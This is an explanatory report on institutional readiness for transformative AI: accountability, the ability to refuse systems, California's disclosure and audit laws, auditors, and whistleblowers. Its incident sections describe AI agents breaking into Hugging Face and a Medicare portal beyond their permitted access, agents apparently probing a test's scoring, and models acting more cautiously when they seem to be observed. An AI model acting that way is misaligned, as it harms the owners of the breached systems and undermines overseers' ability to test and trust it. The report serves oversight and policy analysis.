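# Preparing institutions for transformative AI: accountability, the capacity to refuse, and tests of readiness

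## What institutions would have to be able to do

Preparing institutions for transformative AI means building, ahead of time, the abilities that governments, courts, companies and civic bodies would need if AI changed the economy, security and government as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The two most important are the ability to hold the people who build and use powerful AI to account, and the ability to refuse a harmful system even when someone else is going ahead with it. Both problems predate AI, and much of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from the study of government.

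### Transformative AI, its developers, and institutions

The usual definition of *transformative AI* comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on the size of the effect rather than on ability, unlike the more familiar term artificial general intelligence, which means a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky wanted to include systems that fall well short of that ability but still change the world, for instance by speeding up research in a few important sciences.

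People tend to underestimate how large a change the definition of transformative AI describes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than during any other event, including the Black Death and both world wars. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds that the change would happen over a much shorter time than the earlier revolutions took.

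*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what the definition's phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Nobody can confirm an effect of that size until it has happened, which is too late for anyone hoping to prepare. Karnofsky proposed a more concrete version. One of its tests is whether AI could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2025), in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, put more emphasis on ability. They borrow a description from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of millions of systems as good as the best human minds in nearly every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. For institutions the effect is what matters, because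 a court or a tax office has to cope with what AI does to its work, whatever the AI is called.

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An *institution* is a rule that people in a society generally follow, or an organisation that makes, applies or depends on such rules. Institutions may be public or private, and include laws, regulators, insurers, universities, professional codes and the customs of a trade.

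Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, use "institutions" in a similarly broad sense, and they explain why institutions matter with a case from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed between 30 and 50 percent of Europe's population and made labour scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger, while lords in Western Europe did not, and feudalism weakened. A modest difference in institutions decided the outcome of the same shock. Nagar and Eaves expect the effects of AI to depend on institutions in the same way. One analogy is weak support for a forecast, but it does explain why someone worried about AI might spend time on routine matters such as the staffing of a regulator.

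In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a RAND study, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. They note that private firms do most of the frontier research and that many of the effects fall outside direct state control. So they look to private institutions with some influence over developers: large purchasers who can write safety terms into contracts, investors who can ask about risk before they invest, and insurers who can set conditions.

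### Accountability in three steps

Politicians use the word "accountability" for almost anything they approve of. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared the concept to a dustbin full of good intentions, and proposed something narrower that an observer could actually check. Accountability, for Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, is a relationship between an *actor*, whose conduct is in question, and a *forum*, the body to which the actor answers. The forum can be a regulator, a court, a parliament, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. The relationship runs in three steps:

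1. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify that conduct, especially when something has gone wrong.
2. The forum can question the actor, both about whether the information is adequate and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A hygiene inspection of a restaurant kitchen shows three ways accountability can fail. The owner has to keep a log of fridge temperatures. If she fills it in from memory the night before the visit, the informing fails, and the inspector learns nothing from the log, however much power the inspector has. If the log is honest but goes to an office where nobody has time to call and ask why the fridge was at twelve degrees every Monday, the questioning fails. If the inspector does ask, gets a weak answer and can only write it down, the consequences are missing. Better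 logs would not help an office that has no time to ask questions or an inspector who cannot close a kitchen.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens included consequences, arguing that the *possibility* of a sanction separates being held to account from providing information voluntarily. The forum need not punish anyone. He also preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because in many countries an ombudsman cannot impose formal penalties but still gets people redress. The forum may even leave the consequences to others, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then pressures the minister.

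This definition rules out several things that often pass for accountability, including transparency and consultation. A company that posts a long safety document on its website has been transparent, but it has not answered to anybody, because no particular body has to read the document or can demand a better one. Consultation means asking the public for its views before a decision, which is different from justifying the decision afterwards.

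Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the three steps to AI. One of its cases is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Trade-secret claims block the information step. There is hardly any questioning, because neither the company nor the court system has to appear before a body set up to examine the program's errors. Consequences work somewhat better. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence, and several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools.

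COMPAS is a simple statistical model, which researchers found only marginally more accurate than untrained volunteers. Any competent statistician could audit it if given access, so accountability can fail even when an AI system is easy to understand. Accountability can also work, as it does for AI medical devices in the United States, where Rost judged all three steps strong. Makers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees question it, and the Food and Drug Administration can recall a product. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and someone else might rate a borderline case differently from the same record.

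Bovens describes two further complications that matter for AI. He calls the first the problem of many hands. When a decision has passed through a dozen committees and desks, outsiders struggle to find who should answer for it. The second is that accountability serves several purposes, which can conflict. It lets voters control officials, guards against abuse of power, and helps organisations learn from mistakes. Heavy anti-corruption procedures may guard well against abuse but make an agency slower and more timid, which is a poor trade-off if the agency also has to keep up with a changing technology.

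### The capacity to refuse

Accountability in this sense applies after the fact, although Bovens grants that people who expect awkward questions often behave better beforehand. Someone must also be able to stop a system before or while it does harm. The capacity to refuse is an actor's ability to decline a system, halt work on one, or withdraw one already in use. It requires the authority to say no, the information to know when, a workable alternative, and the means to withstand the consequences.

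*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of writing on AI and national sovereignty, describes two hypothetical hospitals that buy technology. At one, an oversight committee has the authority to suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe alternative for running the service. At the other, switching suppliers would be technically easy, but no body with authority is required to consider well-founded evidence against the system.

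The remaining conditions can be missing just as easily. A hospital committee may have full powers and a well-rehearsed paper procedure to fall back on, but if the supplier treats the system's error rates as a trade secret and the nurses who notice mistakes fear for their jobs, the committee will have no reason to meet. Another committee may have all the information it needs and a paper procedure, but no money for the forty extra staff the procedure requires. It can vote to suspend the system, but the queues will force it to reverse the vote within days.

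A legal right to refuse is therefore worth little by itself, because it settles only who may decide. An institution that lacks information will never use the right, or will use it at random. If there is no alternative, refusing hurts the patients the right is meant to protect, and a decent committee will have good reason to hesitate. If nobody can pay for the refusal, it will not last. A supplier who knows that the institution has any of these problems has little reason to fear the clause in the contract.

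Tran treats a contractual right to terminate, or a list of other vendors, as weak evidence that an institution could actually leave its vendor. Better evidence is a tested migration, a funded continuity plan, and staff who still know how to do the work. To leave a cloud provider, a public service may have to rewrite its applications for a different interface, transfer large datasets, replace its identity-checking and monitoring software, and retrain its staff. A domestic supplier is not necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one.

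Maintaining this capacity costs money even in years when nobody refuses anything. Spare staff and duplicate systems look wasteful until they are needed, and Tran concedes that they may lower efficiency in the short run and that some dependencies will remain regardless. An institution that can refuse a system doesn't have to. If it reviews the system, decides to keep it and gives its reasons, it is working properly. An official who has the evidence and the power to act but does nothing is a different failure from the ones above, and more money or better contracts will not fix it.

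The same four conditions apply when a frontier developer decides whether to release a model, but the cost usually includes *competitive pressure*, the loss a company expects if it holds back and a rival does not.

### Preparedness

Preparedness is capacity that exists before anyone needs it. A hospital that drew up its paper procedure during an emergency was not prepared for it, even if it managed well.

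Outsiders mostly see an institution's inputs, meaning its staff, legal powers and plans, but they need to know how it would perform in an actual event. Inputs are easy to count. Tran cites a tally by the National Conference of State Legislatures, according to which all 50 American states had introduced AI legislation by July 2025 and 38 had adopted or enacted around 100 measures. Yet Tran found much patchier evidence on whether anyone can inspect the systems, whether people who raise objections are protected, and whether the remedies work. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them.

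It is hard to judge whether an institution can correct its mistakes, even after the fact. A sound process for doing so may go unused for years because no incident calls for it, so a record without incidents does not show that the ability is missing. Nor is a cancelled project enough to show that the institution has it, since the cause may have been a budget cut or a change in prices. Tran would want records that trace a particular concern to a particular decision before crediting the institution with the cancellation. Without such records, it is sensible to treat the institution's ability as unknown.

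### Rules made too early and rules made too late

A government that writes rules for AI early has to guess what the technology will be like, and it may guess wrong. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations welcomes the law as an important step but warns that it may be premature, tying institutions to a course that does not fit the way AI develops. The think tank adds that if AI begins to speed up its own development, rules could be obsolete within months of taking effect.

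While institutions wait for better information, people build AI infrastructure and come to rely on it, so even an excellent rule may come too late to change anything easily. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that data centres, model platforms and national computing projects become difficult to reverse once investment, technical standards and working habits have settled around them. The argument is theoretical, but the difficulty of changing cloud providers is a familiar example.

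While institutions wait to make new rules, older laws still govern cases that their drafters never imagined. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of American social media platforms, which at first took down deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI) when they were reported as copyright infringement but left them up when the complaint was about privacy. A specific law covered the copyright complaints and none covered the privacy complaints, so the platforms treated them differently without anyone having chosen that as a policy on deepfakes.

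One way to ease the dilemma is to separate capacity from rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that the institutional capacity to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so society cannot wait for the technology to arrive. Trained inspectors, a right to demand information and a tested fallback commit a government to much less than a rule does, and would be useful under many different rules. This seems broadly right, but governments would still have to guess, because inspectors train on a particular technology and their knowledge becomes outdated as it changes. The argument also assumes that transformative AI is possible, a premise Winter and Bullock state openly and do not try to prove. Experts disagree about when it might arrive, and someone who thinks it very distant could reasonably want to spend the money on something else.

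Researchers can investigate three questions now without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive. Can existing institutions hold AI developers, and governments that use AI, to account? Can a developer, a public body or a country refuse a harmful system when others press ahead? How could anyone tell beforehand whether they can do these things?

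## Getting information out of AI developers

Most of what an outsider would want to know about a frontier model is known only inside the company that trained it, through test results, incident logs and the knowledge of its staff. Regulators and courts need some of this information before they can ask the company useful questions. It can come out when the company publishes documents about its safety practices, reports incidents to the government or lets outsiders test its models and controls, or when an employee speaks up. In the United States, the states have written most of the law on this, starting with California.

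### Safety frameworks and model reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those in later rounds of training. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

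The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up across many small incidents, such as a chatbot giving slightly bad medical advice to a million people, even if the total harm is large.

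| What the company must provide | Which companies | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least yearly; changes published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Model report | All covered developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of risks from the company's own internal use of its models | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
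| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

In the framework, a company explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover internal use, since a company can use a powerful model on its own projects well before releasing it to customers.

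California Assembly staff noted in their analysis of the bill that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company has to follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't. But the company also writes the framework, which gives it a reason to keep the wording vague. For example, one developer might promise that outside biologists will test every model for two weeks, while another promises to consult outside experts where appropriate. If both cut their testing to three days, only the first has clearly broken the law. A developer can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, so journalists and rivals can at least see what changed.

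*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind the law. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. The report counts the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

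SB 53 does much more to make developers' statements trustworthy than to help outsiders verify them. It gives no one the right to inspect a developer's premises or run tests on a model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but someone has to find a false statement before the ban can be enforced. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general has general investigative powers, which he used to subpoena OpenAI in September 2026, but investigators normally issue a subpoena only after they suspect a problem.

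The model report is more concrete than the framework because a large developer must use it to summarise the results of its risk assessments for that model. But the company writes the summary itself and may publish it on the day of release, when it is too late for outsiders to object.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems fair. Before California's SB 53, the major developers published frameworks voluntarily, and the state legislature found that some companies' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. A legal duty improves on that, though readers of a framework still learn mostly what a company intends to do.

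Ziosi and her colleagues also ask which companies the law should cover. The thresholds are easy to check, but they measure size, and the Legislature conceded in the text that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. A young company with a very powerful model and little revenue must also report incidents, yet the clause on fines mentions only large developers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the Legislature does not have to follow its advice.

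### Incident reports

A framework describes what should happen, so incident reports are where the government might learn what did. SB 53 counts four things as a *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or removes them without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
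- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, might escape a company's test environment on a Friday and copy files from two other companies' servers before engineers shut it down on Sunday. If nobody were hurt and the repairs cost $3 million, the developer might not have to report it. Losing control of a model isn't reportable on that ground alone unless someone is injured, and the damage would be far below $1 billion. A report would be due only if the agent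 had deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute. An incident that warns of greater danger could therefore go unreported because it did too little harm.

A narrow definition can be justified. The Office of Emergency Services also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and if companies had to report every strange test result, its staff could easily miss an important one. Ziosi and her colleagues list how to sort incident information among the difficult choices in implementing the law. They also conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

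The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time, and one that never notices the incident doesn't have to report it. The law also lets members of the public file reports, but victims can't be relied on to notice incidents. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, and some of the organisations they targeted never noticed.

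Investigators can sometimes get information that the public does not. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 of them publicly. If the figures are right, anyone relying on public disclosures would have missed about two thirds of the incidents. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman described the company's effort to understand such behaviour as extensive and transparent.

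The reports that do arrive are exempt from the state's public records law under SB 53, though officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with the names removed. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and some details would help an attacker. But if one developer has an accident during a test, another running the same kind of test may not hear about it for a year, and then only as part of a total.

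New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days California allows, and sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Because the department already supervises banks and insurers, it may know better than California's emergency agency what to ask a company after reading its report, though this is a guess until the office has handled some reports. The shorter deadline makes companies file required reports sooner but doesn't require any new ones.

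California's government seems to have noticed the gap in its definition. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts whether incident reporting should extend to loss-of-control events. The recommendations he released on 18 November include wider reporting (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

### Laws on outside audits

A weakness of both frameworks and incident reports is that the company is describing itself. SB 53 does little about this. It requires a large developer to state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the developer can lawfully report that they took no part. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits.

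California has started by regulating the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts audits of companies' compliance with the state's AI laws must register from January 2029. A registered auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. It must keep its reports for ten years, and each report must include its findings and limitations. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

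The companion law, SB 813, creates an optional higher grade, the *independent verification organisation*, for auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks. Newsom later ordered officials to publish the entry criteria by May 2027 and open the register the same year.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 creates a legal incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under SB 813 is relevant to the case, although it does not settle it. Nobody knows yet how much weight a court would give this. If judges give it a lot of weight and don't look closely at the quality of the audit, developers will have a reason to seek a lenient one.

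The November recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and release. Wiblin pointed out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law and that the legislature was not due back until 7 December. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, and is campaigning for the plan.

### The White House Accord

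The federal government has taken a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* goes through its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for abilities in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack or otherwise gain unintended access to other systems.
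2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees to it that the company corrects what they found.

Suppose the auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a third of the attempts its agents make to reach outside systems. The auditor tells the board committee, which tells management to fix the monitoring. In Bovens's terms, the forum is the company's own board. A board is a real forum in one respect, since it can usually dismiss the chief executive. But its members have duties to the company, and a finding that would delay a profitable release puts them in an awkward position.

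PYMNTS reports that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

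Some of the commitments were given dates two months later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. This may be harmless if the auditor helps write the standards, but it would then be checking the company against rules it had helped write.

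### Embedded evaluators

In an essay published on 12 September, two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more demanding proposal. He suggested that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, partly so that the world could verify an agreement to slow down. Anthropic would give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

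In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put the idea of auditors working inside AI companies to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo called it extremely naive, arguing that an auditor who goes for drinks with the staff on Friday finds it harder to criticise them on Monday. Krywko also asked Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, who expected the same "cultural capture".

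They also disliked the detailed terms, which would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but an unfavourable finding about a frontier model will often contain proprietary details, and the company would decide which redactions were justified. One remedy would be to let the evaluator say publicly when a redaction has changed the meaning of a report.

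The objection about friendliness is harder to weigh, because an evaluator who visits twice a year will stay more detached but see much less. Bank supervisors have long faced this trade-off, and they commonly rotate staff before they settle in. The pledges at least offer access to people, which Chiodo considers the main thing an auditor needs. He thinks giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

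### Who pays the auditors, and whether they can do the work

An audit firm that depends on fees from a few developers risks its business if it annoys them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". AB 1405 bars auditors with a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Ordinary fees presumably don't count as such an interest, since hardly any auditors would be left if they did, so the problem remains.

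Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop around for the grade they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would make evaluators less likely to lose a contract over a harsh report, provided the developer doesn't choose who gets the money. But a company could still refuse to give access again to a group it found troublesome.

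In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that deals with access more directly. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several groups at once, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a developer to get rid of one critic quietly.

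Making audits compulsory might or might not help. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements would prevent companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects that companies will tend to do the minimum the law requires, and that assessors will then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, depending on the law. Requiring only "an audit" encourages companies to choose the cheapest one. Specifying access, independence and publication leaves less room for that, but such a rule takes longer to write and may be out of date sooner.

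Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues add expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and recommend examining the incentives inside the company as well as the model. The pool of qualified people looks small, but there is no official count, and California's register may provide the first rough one. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, one has gone to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. These moves show how easily a regulator, an auditor and a developer can end up competing for the same person, though nothing about them is improper.

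Even a well-staffed team may get misleading results, because some models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. When the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was bothered that signs of recognising the person, which sometimes appeared in older models' written reasoning, are no longer visible in newer models.

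A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, as a restaurant may cook more carefully when the inspector comes in. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use would be enough, because they reveal a problem only once it has started to happen, and he admits that the field does not know how to solve this. An auditor can still usefully check whether a company locks its test environments, keeps its logs and reads its alerts, because these checks don't depend on how the model behaves under observation.

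### Government testers

Public bodies can test models without depending on fees. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both test frontier models, sometimes before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and both try to break the safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities. They can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which a private auditor would rarely have.

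The British institute is mainly a research organisation. CAISI also develops voluntary standards, and it has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek's without needing permission, because anyone can download them. Both bodies need the developer's agreement to test a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Neither has legal power of its own to demand a model, require a version with the safeguards switched off, or delay a release until tests are finished. According to Crowell & Moring, the arrangement President Trump ordered in June 2026 for government scrutiny of frontier models before release is also voluntary.

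A government tester therefore has to keep developers willing to cooperate, much as a private tester does. Cooperation may work well for years, but it is likely to be weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects a bad result. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a danger that no auditor has looked for. Whistleblower law in most places, including California's general statute, protects people who report that their employer has broken a law. Such laws cover the dangers of AI poorly, because little of what might be dangerous is illegal. For example, an engineer might believe that her company's tests are too weak to show whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. If no law sets a standard for the tests, she has no violation to report, and her employer may be free to fire her for reporting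 the danger.

SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but the protection does not extend to telling journalists. If the company punishes her and she sues, she need only show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to her report.

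A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send each person who files a report a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

These protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies if she works on the safety team. A colleague in sales who sees the same test results does not qualify, and on a plain reading a contractor doesn't either. They must rely on the general law, which requires them to point to a violation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The restriction is hard to justify on safety grounds,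 since the people who run the servers may be the first to notice an AI agent getting into systems it shouldn't.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover far more people. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report a security vulnerability in an AI system, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the conduct they report is legal. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to make her give up these rights.

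The bill would still rely heavily on individual courage. Advocates for whistleblowers often point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial fraud between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in a successful case. The AI bill includes no such reward, and an engineer at a frontier developer may risk a large salary and valuable shares by reporting. She would also need someone in government who could understand a technical disclosure about a model and act on it quickly, and the bill creates no office for that.

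## Turning information into consequences

Learning that an AI system has done something dangerous helps little unless someone can question the company behind it and make the company change. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 show which bodies have the power to do each of these things, and how long each can take.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

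On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical account of the incident, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies ways of controlling AI systems, published its own report. A third report, released the same day by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

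Six weeks is quick for an outside investigation of something this complicated. But no American law entitled METR or Redwood to OpenAI's records, so they depended on the company's cooperation. Neither could make OpenAI answer more questions or change anything.

Public bodies got involved later. In early September, about two months after the attack, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Senate committees can compel documents and testimony, embarrass a company and help bring about a law, but they can't fine anyone. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

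The FTC can demand records and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. Companies often settle such cases by accepting an order that binds them for years. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, only for breaking an existing order.

The closest thing to a formal consequence has been California's lawsuit, filed in November, about four months after the attack, and still undecided. OpenAI also paused some of its training, though no forum required it to. Of the three steps in Bovens's definition, informing went fairly well, largely because Hugging Face spoke up. For the first two months, most of the public questioning came from organisations with no power to insist on an answer.

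### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 110 days after the agent opened the files.

Parliament took only 26 of those days, so a faster committee would have saved little. Most of the delay came before anyone in government could have asked a question. That wait was more than five times California's 15-day limit, though the limit probably wouldn't apply to this incident.

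A delay like this can happen because a company takes 80 days to notice what its agent did and then reports it within four. Or the company might notice on the second day and spend the other 82 deciding what to say. The first company needs better monitoring, and the second needs a deadline with a penalty. Anyone questioning a developer about a late report should therefore first ask when its staff found out.

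Data-breach laws don't help much here because they usually put the duty to notify on whoever held the data, and a health agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face could announce its breach within days because it had detected the intrusion. A victim that detects nothing depends on the developer to tell it, and the developer has an obvious reason to wait.

The hearing could produce answers on the public record and recommendations to the government, but it could not fine OpenAI or order it to stop using a model. Most of the people who could explain what happened also presumably work in California.

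### What each forum can impose

The mildest consequence is damage to a company's reputation, which anyone with an audience can impose, including journalists, METR and a parliamentary committee. Such damage hurts a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but much less if its rivals have had similar accidents. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems in 2026, so a customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic over the Hugging Face attack would not obviously have been safer.

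Customers can do more if they have planned ahead. A health ministry that buys AI services could require the supplier to report any incident affecting the ministry's systems within 72 hours, and withhold payment if the report is late. This works only for organisations that have a contract, and an AI agent can also get into the systems of a company that never bought anything from the agent's developer.

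That company would have to sue. To win damages, it generally has to show a loss, which may be hard if an agent only opened some files. It also has to show that the developer is responsible. The main American hacking statute covers people who intentionally break into computers, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts when an agent breaks in. Some companies have tried to blame the software. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot misled a customer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

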